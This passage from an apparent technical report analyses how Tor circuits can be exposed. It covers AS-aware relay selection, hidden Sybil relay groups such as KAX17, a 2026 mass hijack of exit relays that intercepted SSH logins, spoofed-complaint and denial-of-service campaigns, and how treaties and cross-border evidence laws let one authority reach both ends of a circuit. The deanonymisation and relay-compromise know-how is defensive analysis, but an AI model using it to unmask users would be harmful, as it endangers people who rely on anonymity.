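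Cipollino is also designed to be faster than Astoria. It keeps a few circuits ready, as ordinary Tor does, and checks whether one of them is safe for the website the user wants. It builds a new circuit only if none of them is safe. With four circuits ready, half of the simulated users could reuse one for at least 86% of their requests.

| | Ordinary Tor | Astoria | Cipollino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages loaded over an exposed circuit | 57% | 11% | 1.4% |
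| Different relays used in the test | 623 | 3,104 | 786 |

The second row matters because each additional relay a client uses raises its chance of using a hostile one. Astoria used about five times as many relays as ordinary Tor because it built so many circuits for particular destinations. Cipollino avoided most of that increase, and its median page load took only 1.6 seconds longer than ordinary Tor's. Cipollino's 1.4% has the same weakness as Astoria's 2%, since the researchers used PathCache both to choose the circuits and to evaluate them.

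Better data can't help users who have no safe pair of relays, which is most common when they use a single guard. For these users, Cipollino uses Astoria's method, which limits what any single observer sees but doesn't make the circuits safe.

### Why Tor still has no AS rule

Tor clients still don't compare relays' ASes. One obstacle, according to teor, is that they would need authenticated data on which AS each relay belongs to. Predicting full routes takes far more data. Clients using Cipollino would download 5 to 15 MB a day from a central server. They could check a random sample against the original measurements, but would still depend on the server for the rest.

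Suchy's proposal in *Protecting Tor Circuit path selection from correlation attacks by an autonomous system* included a milder option that forbids only the guard and the exit from sharing an AS and ignores the middle relay. This would need no route prediction, and it would stop one hosting company from hosting both ends of a circuit in a single AS. But it would do little about carriers, which accounted for nearly all the exposed circuits in Edman and Syverson's simulation.

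Even the milder option would make it easier to identify a user's guard. Perry objects to the family and address-block rules because a website's operator can notice which exits a regular visitor never uses. An AS rule would exclude more exits, because large hosting companies have more relays than most families. OVH has 13% of Tor's total weight, and a client with a guard there would never use an OVH exit. If OVH exits also made up 13% of exit selections, the probability of a client missing them all by chance would fall to 1% after about 33 visits over separate circuits. The website's operator would then know which company probably hosts the guard, and that company would be an obvious target for a court order.

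Guard sets would avoid some of these leaks. Tor would sort guards into fixed groups by their place in the network, and each client would choose one group and stay with it. In simulations with past Tor data, an attacker with access to only a few parts of the Internet could get into only a few groups, which limits how many users it can reach. But guard sets cover only the user's side of the circuit, so a carrier that can see a user's connection to the guard could still be on the route from the exit to the destination.

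Proposal 354 would move Tor further away from an AS rule, since clients would stop comparing the guard with the exit altogether.

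## Incidents in which nominally separate relays fell to one party

Relays on the live Tor network with different names, addresses and sometimes owners have come under one party's control or gone offline for the same reason. The incidents show how this happened, and they add to the evidence from simulations and traceroutes about who could watch both ends of a circuit.

### KAX17 and other hidden operators

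The simplest way to control relays that look independent is to set them up yourself and not declare them as a family. Researchers call this a Sybil attack. *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (2016) cites Douceur's 2002 result that guaranteeing prevention requires a central authority to verify newcomers. Tor avoids central control by design, and it has grown partly because volunteers can set up relays quickly and anonymously. Some of the hidden groups in the 2016 study intercepted users' traffic, some ran denial-of-service attacks, and some were research projects.

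nusenu discovered the best-known group and named it KAX17. According to The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays*, nusenu noticed a pattern in 2019 among relays with no contact details and traced it back to 2017. At its peak the group ran more than 900 of Tor's 9,000 to 10,000 relays. At one point users had a 16% chance of getting one of them as their guard, a 35% chance of getting one as the middle relay, and up to a 5% chance of getting one as the exit.

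If its guard and exit shares peaked at the same time, KAX17 could have exposed 0.8% of circuits (16% × 5%). The family check could not prevent this because the group declared no relay family. The address check would have caught few guard–exit pairs because the relays were in more than 50 ASes. Even a rule against using two relays in the same AS would have rejected only about one in 50 of the group's pairs if its relays were spread evenly over 50 ASes.

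Exposing whole circuits may not have been the aim. Hostile operators usually prefer exits, where they can read or change unencrypted traffic. One group that nusenu tracked replaced Bitcoin addresses in web pages to steal payments. *KAX17 threat actor is attempting to deanonymize Tor users* (Paganini, 2021) mentions another nusenu report, which put a single actor's share of exits at about 23% in May 2020. KAX17, by contrast, ran mostly guards and middle relays.

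An attacker can use middle relays to discover an onion service's guard. With 35% of middle positions, KAX17 would have had an 88% chance of being next to the guard at least once in five circuits, if the service picked a new middle relay each time. Neal Krawetz, an independent researcher, told The Record that so many guards and middle relays could certainly help identify onion services.

The Tor Project removed KAX17's exits in October 2020 and more of its relays in October and November 2021. In *Recent rejection of relays*, Koppen (2021) reported that the November removal covered roughly 600 relays, nearly all of which could serve only as middle relays. The Tor Project had no evidence that the relays had been used in attacks, but removed them because attacks from the middle position are possible. Koppen added that the Tor Project had already been tracking some of them, but that an outsider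 had independently reported a large part of the group.

Nobody has publicly established who ran KAX17 or why. One of its early relays listed an email address, and someone used the same address on a Tor mailing list to argue against removing the group's relays. nusenu doubts that KAX17 was an academic project, since researchers rarely run more than 500 relays for years or replace those that Tor removes. The Record described a state as the likely operator because the group paid for hundreds of fast servers with no financial return. Neither nusenu nor the Tor Project would name a suspect.

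Groups whose relays all join at once are easier to spot. In November 2020, 253 new exits set off one of the Tor Project's alarms, and the project removed them, as Koppen confirmed on the mailing list (Corl3ss, Koppen and mpan (2020), in *253 new exits*). Five years later, more than 900 non-exit relays appeared together, with nicknames and contact details copied from existing relays. In *Sybil Attack on 2025-11-20*, an operator called forest, whose own relay had been copied, found it odd that anyone capable would be so conspicuous, and wondered whether a careless researcher was responsible.

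The copies exposed a weakness in statistics that group relays by contact details, because anyone can copy those details. Family certificates are harder to fake, since each is tied to one relay's identity key.

### Relays with a common sponsor

Relays with separate owners can also share a source of money. SecurityWeek's *Tor Network Removes Risky Relays Associated With Cryptocurrency Scheme* reports that in November 2023 the directory authorities voted to remove relays connected with a scheme that paid operators in cryptocurrency tokens. Security Affairs identified the scheme as ATOR and cited reports that more than 1,000 relays had shut down.

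The Tor Project said it removed the relays partly because they did not meet its requirements and because such schemes threatened the network's integrity. *Safeguarding the Tor network* (isabela, 2023) also acknowledged that the removals had started a wider debate about how to reward relay operators. In the post's forum thread, one user complained that the Tor Project should have warned them months earlier. The reply was that the Tor Project had been in contact with the scheme and had not at first thought the association harmful.

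Two relay operators who receive tokens from the same scheme have no reason to declare a family, because they don't manage each other's relays. But the scheme's sponsor could still influence both, for example by paying only operators who install certain software.

### The October 2026 hijack

In the autumn of 2026 an attacker took over hundreds of other people's Tor exits. The main accounts are KABA.CX's *How I got over 300 Tor exit nodes removed* (2026), by the Swiss security engineer who discovered the attack, and a post by one of the victims, which Antipov summarises in *Сеть Tor взломали изнутри* (2026).

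| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August | The attacker logs in to a management server of the exit operator Quetzalcoatl and installs a program called Ebury |
| 1 October | The first relays change the rules on which traffic they accept |
| 2 October, 09:35 | 333 exits start redirecting users' connections |
| 2 October, evening | The engineer reports the attack to the Tor Project |
| 4 October | The Tor Project alerts operators, and the directory authorities label the relays as bad exits |
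| 5 October | The attacker restarts many of the relays, but clients will use them only as middle relays; by the end of the day all the infected servers are offline |

Ebury infects Linux servers and hides inside SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a remote machine. It steals login details and lets the attacker return later. At Quetzalcoatl, the attacker disguised it as a system library and left the SSH programs unchanged, which made it harder to notice.

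The attacker used the infected servers to collect more passwords and rewrote their exit policies to attract suitable traffic. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijacked Over 300 Tor Exit Relays to Intercept SSH Connections* (2026) cites an analysis of directory data that found 342 relays newly accepting SSH and another 24 that had not been exits before. The relays also stopped accepting encrypted mail connections, and most began accepting unencrypted ones.

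SSH connections through these exits went to one of 12 interception servers. Sometimes the interception server used its own cryptographic key to impersonate the destination. Users who had connected to the real machine before saw a warning that its key had changed. If they ignored the warning and typed their password, the attacker could steal it, log in to the real machine, watch every command and try to install Ebury there too. Logging in with a key instead of a password prevented this, because the user's signature is valid for only one session.

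Encrypted web traffic passed through normally. Years earlier, the Tor Project had announced in *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network* that its browser would accept only encrypted websites by default, partly to make hostile exits less profitable. SSH passwords and old-fashioned email were among the data still worth stealing.

The engineer found the attack by chance, when one of their SSH connections produced the warning. They wrote a script that connected one of their servers to another through each of Tor's roughly 3,000 exits. The first server checked the key it received, and the second checked which address the connection came from. About a dozen exits delivered a false key. More than 300 others delivered the right key, but the connection arrived from an interception server instead of the exit. A scan that looked only for false keys would have missed nearly all the hijacked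 relays.

The 333 relays made up about 11% of Tor's exits but were probably slower than average. At the peak on 4 October, relays with the attacker's exit policy had 7.46% of exit capacity. According to the directory analysis, there were 377 such relays, belonging to 59 operators, though a matching policy doesn't prove a break-in. Cimpanu (2026), in *Risky Bulletin*, ranks the hijack among the largest security incidents in Tor's history.

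Even if all 59 operators had declared their families correctly, clients would still have treated different operators' relays as independent. The damage to anonymity was limited because the attacker had mainly taken exits. If the break-ins had also given the attacker 7.46% of guard selections, about 0.56% of circuits would have been exposed.

The attacker had access to Quetzalcoatl's systems for five weeks before redirecting any traffic. There is no evidence that anyone recorded the timing of users' traffic during that period, but anyone with full control of a server could have, and the scan that uncovered the hijack would not have detected it.

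### How the attacker got in

By late October nobody knew how the attacker had got into so many servers. Some operators suspected that the attacker had broken in through a hosting company, but KABA.CX calls this "just a theory floating around". The engineer also considers the attacker's identity an open question, although Ebury and the hunt for passwords would suit a criminal group seeking money.

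The attacker at Quetzalcoatl entered the correct password on the first attempt, which practically rules out guessing. The password could still have come from a breach at a host that stored its customers' passwords, or from malware on another machine that somebody had once used to log in. The attacker used the management server to reach a second server, which ran two exits.

In another incident, in January 2026, ransomware overwrote the disk of a relay at the hosting company HostSlick, even though the relay installed security updates automatically. The operator, skankhunt42 (2026), reported in *Tor Node infected with ransomware* that other servers accepting the same SSH key showed no unusual logins. Those servers would have been obvious targets for an attacker who had stolen the key, so the break-in may have come through the host. The operator had not established the cause in that first report,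 and nothing connects the incident with the October hijack.

Old stolen passwords are a rival explanation. The security company ESET estimated in 2024 that Ebury had infected almost 400,000 servers, more than 100,000 of which were still infected at the end of 2023. In a message the engineer quotes, Marc-Etienne M. Léveillé said there were "most likely other compromised Tor relays out there". An attacker with enough stolen passwords could have found logins for hundreds of relays among them, without breaking into any hosting company.

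The two explanations call for different precautions. If the attacker got in through a hosting company, operators could have limited the damage by renting from several. If the attacker had a collection of passwords, using more companies would have made no difference, but turning off password logins would have helped a great deal.

### The claim about German police

In September 2024, nusenu (2024) quoted a reporter who claimed to have evidence that German police had located the entry relays of onion services in several cases and identified Tor users as a result. According to the reporter, this happened at least between the third quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2021 and affected both versions of onion service addresses then in use.

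To identify anyone, the police would also have needed to learn who connected to the guard, for example from its hosting company or the user's Internet provider. German police are well placed to do this because relays in Germany have almost a third of Tor's weight in 2026. Neither the family check nor the address check tests whether relays are under the same government.

The quoted claim leaves open how the police found the guards. They could have run their own relays, as KAX17 did, ordered providers to record traffic, or both. Spreading honest relays over more countries would not have stopped them if they ran their own. But if they depended on German providers, users whose guards and Internet providers were abroad would have been much harder to identify.

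nusenu remarked that the period was familiar from KAX17, but wrote only "maybe, maybe not" about a connection. The overlap is weak evidence, because KAX17 operated from 2017 to 2021 and would have overlapped with almost any investigation in those years.

### Forged traffic and complaints to hosts

In autumn 2024 somebody took relays offline without controlling any relay, network or hosting company. The attacker sent large numbers of connection requests to SSH servers, forging the addresses of Tor relays as the sender. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024) explains that the attacker targeted networks likely to complain about break-in attempts, sometimes automatically. The complaints went to the relays' hosting companies, which often shut down a server after a few complaints and allow no appeal. CyberInsider's *Tor relays targeted in IP spoofing campaign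 causing widespread disruptions* reported that the attacker also forged the addresses of directory authorities.

Operators worked out from unexpected replies that somebody else was sending requests under their relays' IP addresses. In *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*, one operator describes receiving a complaint through Hetzner and finding no matching outgoing traffic in the logs, though all four of the operator's relays were getting a trickle of replies from SSH servers they had never contacted.

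The Tor Project announced on 7 November that volunteers and Andrew Morris of the security company GreyNoise had helped find the source and shut it down. gus (2024) wrote in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* that the attack had temporarily taken only a few relays offline and had not affected users. Operators who replied were less sure. One said that an operator called Marie had lost ten servers at IONOS at once and that about ten others there had gone offline at the same time. Another had lost a relay at dataclub.eu without notice. Hetzner was still forwarding complaints, including one about just nine connection attempts.

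Marie thought other factors might have contributed, since 13 very cheap servers could have looked like abuse in themselves. The replacements were hosted by Strato, a different company, but in the same data centre as the old ones. Anyone who counted companies would have thought the relays had become more diverse, but a fire or a raid at that building could still have stopped them all.

A relay's network can also change without its operator choosing a new host. *OneProvider using now Scaleway AS* describes how DeuZa had been running three exits through OneProvider, a company with a reputation for tolerating Tor. In May 2026, a fourth server from OneProvider turned out to be in Scaleway's network and was suspended in less than 24 hours.

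The forged-traffic campaign worked across many hosts because they handled complaints similarly. Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders, pointed out in the same discussion that repeating it would require only a provider that lets customers send packets with false addresses. Tor's path rules didn't affect the attack because they determine which relays a client combines, not whether those relays stay online.

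### Denial of service through shared software

All relays have to perform the same cryptographic steps when a client builds a circuit, so an attacker can overload relays in any country, at any host, by opening huge numbers of circuits. Each circuit uses some of the relay's computing time when it is built and some of its memory while it stays open, even if it carries no traffic.

This appears to have happened in the summer of 2026. Tor at 1AEO (2026) reported in *Circuit-building DoS wave* that the number of open circuits on its guards began to climb on 25 June. It reached about 20 times the normal level on 5 July and was still five to six times normal on 10 July.

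1AEO then checked the public data for the whole network (*The Tor Network's Circuit-Building DoS Wave in June–July 2026*, 2026). Relays publish a notice when they run short of memory, computing power or connections. On 12 July, 1,265 of 10,276 relays (12.3%) had such a notice. The share was 17.9% for relays that could serve as guards but not exits, and 6.3% for those that could serve as exits but not guards.

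During the surge, the number of running relays never fell more than 4.8% below the previous week's average of 9,802, but relays dropped out of the list and came back about three times as often as before. The data don't show who was responsible or whether a single attacker caused all of it. They also don't show how many relays were overloaded at any one moment, because an overload notice can remain for 72 hours after the problem ends.

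*Tor Updates DoS Defenses Again as Relay Attacks Continue* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in mid-November that Tor 0.4.9.17 had fixed several security problems, including one in how the built-in defences handled IPv6. Shared software makes such repairs quicker, because one release can protect every relay that installs it, but it also means that one flaw can affect all of them. The same would be true of AI keyholders in ten countries who all used the same signing program.

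Overloading relays could indirectly help someone who also runs hostile guards to identify users, because a client whose guard stops responding has to use another one, which may be hostile. *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol* (Perry, 2023) lists both denial of service against relays and remotely induced guard changes among the ways to manipulate clients. There is no evidence that the 2026 attacks had this purpose.

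### Why the known cases don't give a frequency

The hijack alone is enough to show that relays don't fail independently, since dozens of operators apparently fell to the same attacker within weeks.

We can't infer how often this happens from the number of known groups, because nobody has a good estimate of the fraction of hidden groups that observers notice. Five known groups could mean that only five existed and observers found them all, or that 50 existed and observers found a tenth.

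The known cases are also probably the conspicuous ones. The November 2025 relays joined in a large group with stolen names, and the October 2026 attacker triggered warnings on users' screens. A patient operator who added a few relays a month, filled in believable contact details and only recorded traffic would avoid both mistakes.

More discoveries after 2021 could reflect better detection instead of more attacks. When asked in December 2021 which large malicious groups the Tor Project had found by itself in recent years, Koppen answered that it had no hard data, partly because it had not looked closely enough, and that it had begun doing more of this work itself at the start of that year. Removals are not a reliable count of attacks either, since the Tor Project removed about 600 relays in November 2021 without evidence that they had attacked anybody.

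### Perry's argument against the record

Perry argues in proposal 354 that there is no known case of relays correlating the two ends of a circuit without guard discovery or similar help. KAX17 is consistent with this, since it concentrated on the positions best suited to finding guards. The claim that German police located entry relays first is also consistent with it. The 2026 hijack is little evidence either way, because the attacker wanted passwords and didn't need to identify users.

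An attack from 2014 comes closest to a counterexample. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *How the Tor traffic confirmation attack affects SecureDrop users* discusses it because the attackers seemed to be targeting people who ran or visited onion services, which the foundation's whistleblowing system, SecureDrop, relies on. Hostile relays at one end wrote a hidden signal into the headers of cells, and hostile guards at the other end read it. Since the attackers ran the user's guard themselves, they didn't have to discover which relay it was.

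Perry's 2023 threat model classes header manipulation as a covert channel, separately from observing traffic. Perry's statement still holds if "correlation" means comparing timing and volume, but the 2014 attack contradicts it if the word includes any method relays use to link the two ends. The statement also covers only known cases. KAX17 ran guards and exits for years, and nobody has been able to say whether it compared their traffic.

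KAX17 supports Perry's other point, that hostile operators can avoid the family check. The hijack supports the opposing argument about honest operators. Quetzalcoatl, whose management server the attacker entered, was the largest exit operator and ran only exits. Its family declarations were imperfect. Nothing to Hide's *View Relay "Quetzalcoatl"* lists 258 relays for the operator but a family of 169 for one of them, and Nothing to Hide lists a family of 96 for another. This mattered little because Quetzalcoatl ran no guards.

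A break-in at prsv.ch, which runs many guards as well as exits, could be far more serious. If prsv.ch declares them all as one family, an attacker who wanted both ends of a circuit would today have to delete the declarations, just as the October attacker rewrote exit policies. The change would appear in the public directory. Under proposal 354, the attacker could leave the declarations alone and wait for clients to choose one of the guards and one of the exits for the same circuit.

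## Laws, treaties and owners that tie separate places together

A court can also reach relays in many countries through a single operator. The relays of prsv.ch are in 15 countries, but an order to the people who run them could cover every relay. Hosting companies, carriers and governments create similar ties between relays with different operators. *20,000 In League Under the Sea* (Jaggard, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) shows how to map these ties and estimate the chance that one adversary sees both ends of a circuit.

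### A map of who can compromise whom

An arrow from one box to another on the map means that an adversary who controls the first may gain control of the second. A relay can have arrows from its operator, family, hosting company and country. The hosting company may have arrows from a parent corporation and from the country whose laws bind it. The routes between user and guard and between exit and website have arrows from the ASes and exchange points along them, which have arrows from their owners. Treaties connect countries. Relays also carry labels for their software and hardware, so a user who distrusts an operating system can assign a higher risk to every relay that runs it.

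Public data cover relay families, ASes, internet exchanges, countries and treaties. Users have to add hosting companies, parent corporations and individual operators themselves. This gap is serious because Tor's own checks also miss ties through these companies and operators.

To get from the map to a probability, the researchers turn it into a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which the chance of each event depends on the events that could cause it. For any box, the chance of compromise is

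1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… × (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…

Each p is the chance that control passes along an arrow from a compromised box to this one. Each r is a separate risk, such as outdated software. By default, p is 1, so an adversary who controls a company controls everything it owns.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain government is hostile. If it is, it has a 50% chance of getting into each of two hosting companies in its country. Each company also has a 2% risk of its own. Each company's total risk is therefore 51% (1 − 0.5 × 0.98) if the government is hostile and 2% if it isn't, or 6.9% overall. The chance of losing both companies is 2.6% (0.1 × 0.51² + 0.9 × 0.02²), more than five times the roughly 0.5% (6.9% squared) it would be if their risks were independent.

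A diagram of a real network has too many boxes for this kind of arithmetic, so a computer draws thousands of random adversaries from it and counts how many hold both ends. The method handles limited resources less well. If an Internet provider has only enough staff to watch four links, the diagram can set the average at four but can't cap it there, so in some draws the provider may watch ten.

### An adversary called The Man

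Jaggard and colleagues invented an example adversary called The Man, who might control any relay family and any organisation that owns ASes or exchanges. They assumed a 10% chance that he controlled each organisation. For relay families, the chance ranged from 10% for those that had hardly been online that month to 0.1% for those that had been online throughout. The researchers reasoned that running a relay for a long time costs a spy money and may require official approval.

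The researchers simulated Tor users in 58 networks that accounted for about 95% of client traffic in an earlier measurement. The Man could see both ends of 13.2% of circuits on average, ranging from 10.8% to 16.4% depending on the network. With only one organisation on each side, the figure would have been 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

The gap arises largely because traffic crosses several networks on each side. If four different organisations can watch each side, the chance that The Man controls at least one of the four is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and the chance that he can watch both sides is about 12%. If one organisation is on both sides, with three others on each, the chance that he can watch both rises to about 17%. The risk therefore depends on both shared carriers and the number of separate companies that could betray the user.

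When clients picked the relays least likely to be under The Man's control, the average for a chat service fell from 13.2% to 4.6%. Moving the service's server to a better network cut it to 1.7%. The paper presents this only as a proof of concept, because such choices can reveal a user's location and attract hostile relays. Later trials confirmed these risks.

The Man is also an incomplete test of the map. The map has boxes for governments, but controlling one company makes The Man no more or less likely to control another, even if both are subject to the same court.

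### Adding a common cause to the formula

The basic formula for an exposed circuit is g × e, the hostile share of guard selections times the hostile share of exit selections. To include a common cause, let q be the chance that one authority reaches both ends of the circuit. There are then two ways to lose it:

1. With probability q, the authority reaches both ends, and the circuit is exposed whoever runs the relays.
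2. With probability 1 − q, it does not, and the circuit is exposed only if both relays happen to be hostile, which has probability g × e.

Adding the two gives

P = q + (1 − q) × g × e

With g and e both at 10% and q at 5%, P is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595. The risk rises from 1% to about 6%.

| Chance that one authority reaches both ends (q) | Risk if 10% of guards and exits are hostile | Risk if 1% are hostile |
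|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 20.0% |

The overall risk, P, can never be lower than q, the probability of a common cause. When q is 5%, removing nine tenths of the hostile relays reduces P only from 6% to 5%. Without a common cause, removing them would reduce P a hundredfold.

The value of q is hard to know. It is the product of the share of circuits with both ends under one authority and the chance that the authority is watching them. Germany has 31.5% of Tor's weight. If it has the same share of both guard and exit selections, about 10% of circuits have both relays there. A q of 5% would then mean that German authorities had a 50% chance of watching any such circuit, which seems far too high for ordinary users but could be too low for the target of a major investigation. The formula also assumes that the two routes to exposure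 are independent, so it would need another term for a government that both runs hostile relays and orders companies to record traffic.

### How far treaties extend a state's reach

A mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT) obliges its parties to help one another with criminal investigations. Jaggard and colleagues took their treaties from a database that one of them, Sarah Cortes, compiled. They kept the 559 bilateral treaties that were in force and covered criminal matters other than extradition.

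The researchers invented states by combining real ones, to avoid arguments about what real governments can do. A program picked undersea cables at random, favouring those with high capacity, and added countries where the cables came ashore to the invented state. Cable capacity stood in for a state's power to watch traffic. Different limits on capacity, treaty partners or the number of countries produced three states of different strengths.

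Next they paired traceroutes from 57 Tor relays, one for each side of a circuit, and looked up the country of every address along each route. A state could watch a side if any address on that side was in its territory.

| Countries and territories in the invented state | Cable capacity, alone | Cable capacity, with treaty partners | Both ends visible, alone | Both ends visible, with treaty partners |
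|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Guatemala, Japan, Singapore, Spain | 39.8% | 93.8% | 1.9% | 73.7% |
| Ecuador, Fiji, Guam, Qatar | 15.4% | 34.6% | under 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Fourteen with little capacity, including Albania and Tanzania | 6.9% | 15.4% | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

Partners helped in two ways. Some could already see both ends and only had to share what they found, which alone raised the first state's total from 1.9% to 66%. Others could see one end while the state saw the other, which alone raised it to 24.8%.

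The 1.9% is far below the 85% that Nithyanand and colleagues found for states, but they studied people using Tor inside the state's own borders, while here the user and the website could be anywhere.

The researchers also gave each partner only a 50% chance of cooperating. Over 10,000 trials, the first state's total was 12.7% at the 10th percentile, 31.7% at the median and 72% at the 90th percentile. The median was higher, at 59.6%, when partners could offer only the first kind of help, even though extra help can't reduce what a state sees. This is probably because the trials split into two groups, depending on whether one dominant partner cooperated, and the median fell in a different group each time. That partner was probably the United States, which had the most cable capacity. If this explanation is right, having a treaty with the dominant partner matters much more than the number of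 treaties.

These percentages are rough because the study treated every relay as both a guard and an exit and ignored bandwidth. It also assumed that traffic takes the same route in both directions and that a cooperating partner shares everything it can see. If the first state instead used its reach for one circuit in ten, its treaties would raise q from 0.19% to 7.4%. With a tenth of guards and exits hostile, the total risk would rise from 1.2% to 8.3%.

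### How a request travels, and who can stop it

Under these treaties, a government sends its request to a designated office in the other country, called the central authority (Cortes, 2015, *MLAT Jiu-Jitsu and Tor*). In the United States, this is the Attorney General's responsibility. If the Attorney General agrees to help and someone has to hand over evidence, American officials must then get an order from an American court (Cortes, 2015; CSIS, *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*).

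In 2011 Britain used a treaty with the United States to request interviews that Boston College had recorded with former members of the Irish Republican Army. The college had promised to keep them confidential until the speakers died. The US government obtained subpoenas and argued that only the Attorney General could refuse or narrow a request under the treaty. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that judges could cancel such subpoenas, but it still ordered the college to hand over recordings.

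A request can therefore fail at the central authority or in court. Treaties list grounds for refusal. The US treaty with Britain excludes political offences and requests that conflict with important public policy, while the one with Russia has no exception for political offences. Cortes argues that such protections have been disappearing. Many recent treaties, for example, no longer require the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

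After a country refuses a surveillance request, foreign investigators may still gather evidence there and ask again. The Netherlands turned down American investigators' first request to monitor Henk Rommy, a Dutch drug trafficker, because they lacked probable cause. The Americans used an informant in the Netherlands anyway, then made a second request with the new evidence. The Dutch granted it, and an American court later upheld Rommy's conviction.

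Cortes also describes a hypothetical attack on Tor, the "MLAT cartel attack". In the example, a corrupt Australian police agency wants to identify a journalist's source. It asks treaty partners to have their Internet companies intercept the journalist's traffic, and follows the circuit from one relay to the next. Cortes does not present a real case of this attack.

A simple count of treaties would be a poor guide to which countries Tor should avoid, although Cortes suggests that Tor could avoid those with many. The Cook Islands have about 150 treaty relationships, according to Cortes, but are very unlikely to be among the main threats to Tor users. Countries outside the treaty system can also be dangerous. In another of Cortes's examples, Iran records traffic on its own initiative and later gives it to Australia.

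### Orders that go straight to the company

Newer laws let investigators bypass the other country's government. In February 2018 the US Supreme Court heard a case about whether American authorities could seize data an American company kept on its foreign subsidiaries' servers. Wery (2018), in *L'avenir du cloud se joue … devant la cour suprême américaine*, warned that a win for the government could disrupt the whole cloud industry. Before the court ruled, Congress settled the question by passing the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American technology companies wherever the data are stored.

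The act also allows agreements that let a foreign government send its orders directly to American companies. Lawfare, a legal publication, counts two so far, with Britain (in force since 2022) and Australia (since 2024). Talks with Canada and the European Union have been slow. The foreign government may not target Americans, and each agreement expires after five years unless both sides renew it.

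*Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (Balsillie Papers, 2026) reports that Britain made 20,142 requests under its agreement by October 2024, or about 27 a day. BSIA (2026), the Canadian school behind the papers, adds that the requests were overwhelmingly for interception rather than stored data. This matters for Tor because correlating traffic usually means recording it as it passes. BSIA opposes a Canadian agreement and calls the British one persistent surveillance at scale. Salgado (2025), in *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits*, takes the same early results as a sign that such agreements are valuable and worth getting right. The number of requests is consistent with either view because it doesn't show how many were justified.

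The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied in every member state except Denmark since 18 August 2026 (Clifford Chance, *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive*, 2026). It lets an authority in one member state order a company established or represented in another to produce data, wherever the data are stored (Orrick, *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence*, 2026). The rules also cover foreign companies with enough business in the EU, which must appoint a representative there.

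*The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) describes the procedure. The company normally has 10 days to comply, or 8 hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to life. It usually receives a standard certificate instead of the order itself, so it may not be able to tell whether the order has a sound basis. If it doesn't comply, it can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

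About three quarters of Tor's weight is in the EU. If guards and exits are spread in the same way, around 57% of circuits have both their guard and exit there, compared with 10% for Germany alone. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, one prosecutor with a judge's approval can now, in principle, send orders to the companies at both ends of most Tor circuits. The Regulation excludes real-time interception, however, and Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* notes that it covers only data already stored when the order arrives. A company that has never recorded the timing of a relay's traffic has no data useful for correlation.

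The system is also far from complete. In March the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not reported fully adopting the accompanying directive into national law, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) still found significant gaps on the day the Regulation took effect, including in the Netherlands, which has almost a fifth of Tor's weight.

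### The owner's home country

The CLOUD Act makes a company's nationality as important as the location of its servers. A data centre in Frankfurt that belongs to an American company is subject to both German and American law. An order to Amazon's head office could have covered both ends of the Cloud-based Onion Routing test circuit that used its American and European data centres.

The Balsillie Papers treat Microsoft's June 2025 testimony to the French Senate as proof that US-based companies cannot guarantee to keep foreign customers' data out of reach of American legal process, whatever their contracts promise. The lack of a guarantee doesn't show how often American authorities use this legal power against foreign customers.

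Governments now openly disagree about the US CLOUD Act. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which sets four levels of independence from foreign control for cloud services. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that the CLOUD Act would prevent any American provider from legally meeting the proposal's standards. On 23 November the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, sent American diplomats a memo telling them to counter foreign concerns about the CLOUD Act, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats* (2026). They have until 19 December to raise the matter with their counterparts, according to EconoTimes (2026), citing Reuters.

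Under the e-Evidence rules, a company may object to an order that would force it to break another country's law. A court must then weigh the interests of both countries. An agreement between the EU and the United States could remove some conflicts between their laws, leaving companies fewer grounds to object.

### What a border still costs

Relays in different countries still give some protection, because a treaty request needs the approval of a second government and often of a court, and each can delay or refuse it. The Boston College case took about two years, though that may not be typical. In two years, a Tor client that kept each guard for 120 days would go through about six. By the time the order arrived, the user would have left the guard named in it, and there might be no record of the old traffic.

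The e-Evidence deadline of 10 days is well within a guard's normal lifetime, but some checks remain. A judge must issue or approve any order for traffic data, and the suspected offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, although certain computer crimes qualify whatever the sentence. In some cases the authorities in the company's chosen country are also notified and have 10 days to refuse, for example because the order would plainly breach fundamental rights. In an emergency the company hands over the data first, and those authorities have 96 hours to object to their use. Police investigating someone within their own country usually don't need a foreign government's consent.

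An investigation that crosses borders is also harder to keep secret, because more officials, judges and lawyers learn about it. The Boston College request became a public controversy, and Senator John Kerry urged the State Department to get Britain to withdraw it. An agency that wants to watch a journalist secretly has good reason to avoid such attention.

Governments that trust each other have ways around the formal process. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, allows a country to pass on information from its own investigations without a request. European treaties provide for joint investigation teams, in which each member can ask their own country's authorities to act, as they would in a domestic case. Intelligence agencies may share what they collect without using these treaties. A border therefore offers more protection against an ordinary police force than against a close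 alliance of intelligence services.

Treaties and foreign ownership increase the share of circuits that an authority could reach, but delays, reviews and refusals reduce the chance that it reaches them in time. Both affect q in the formula, so we can't work out q from a count of treaties or countries alone.

### Being forced to disclose and being forced to act

An order to disclose requires people to hand over information they already have, while an order to act requires them to do something new, such as recording traffic, installing altered software or signing a message with their key.

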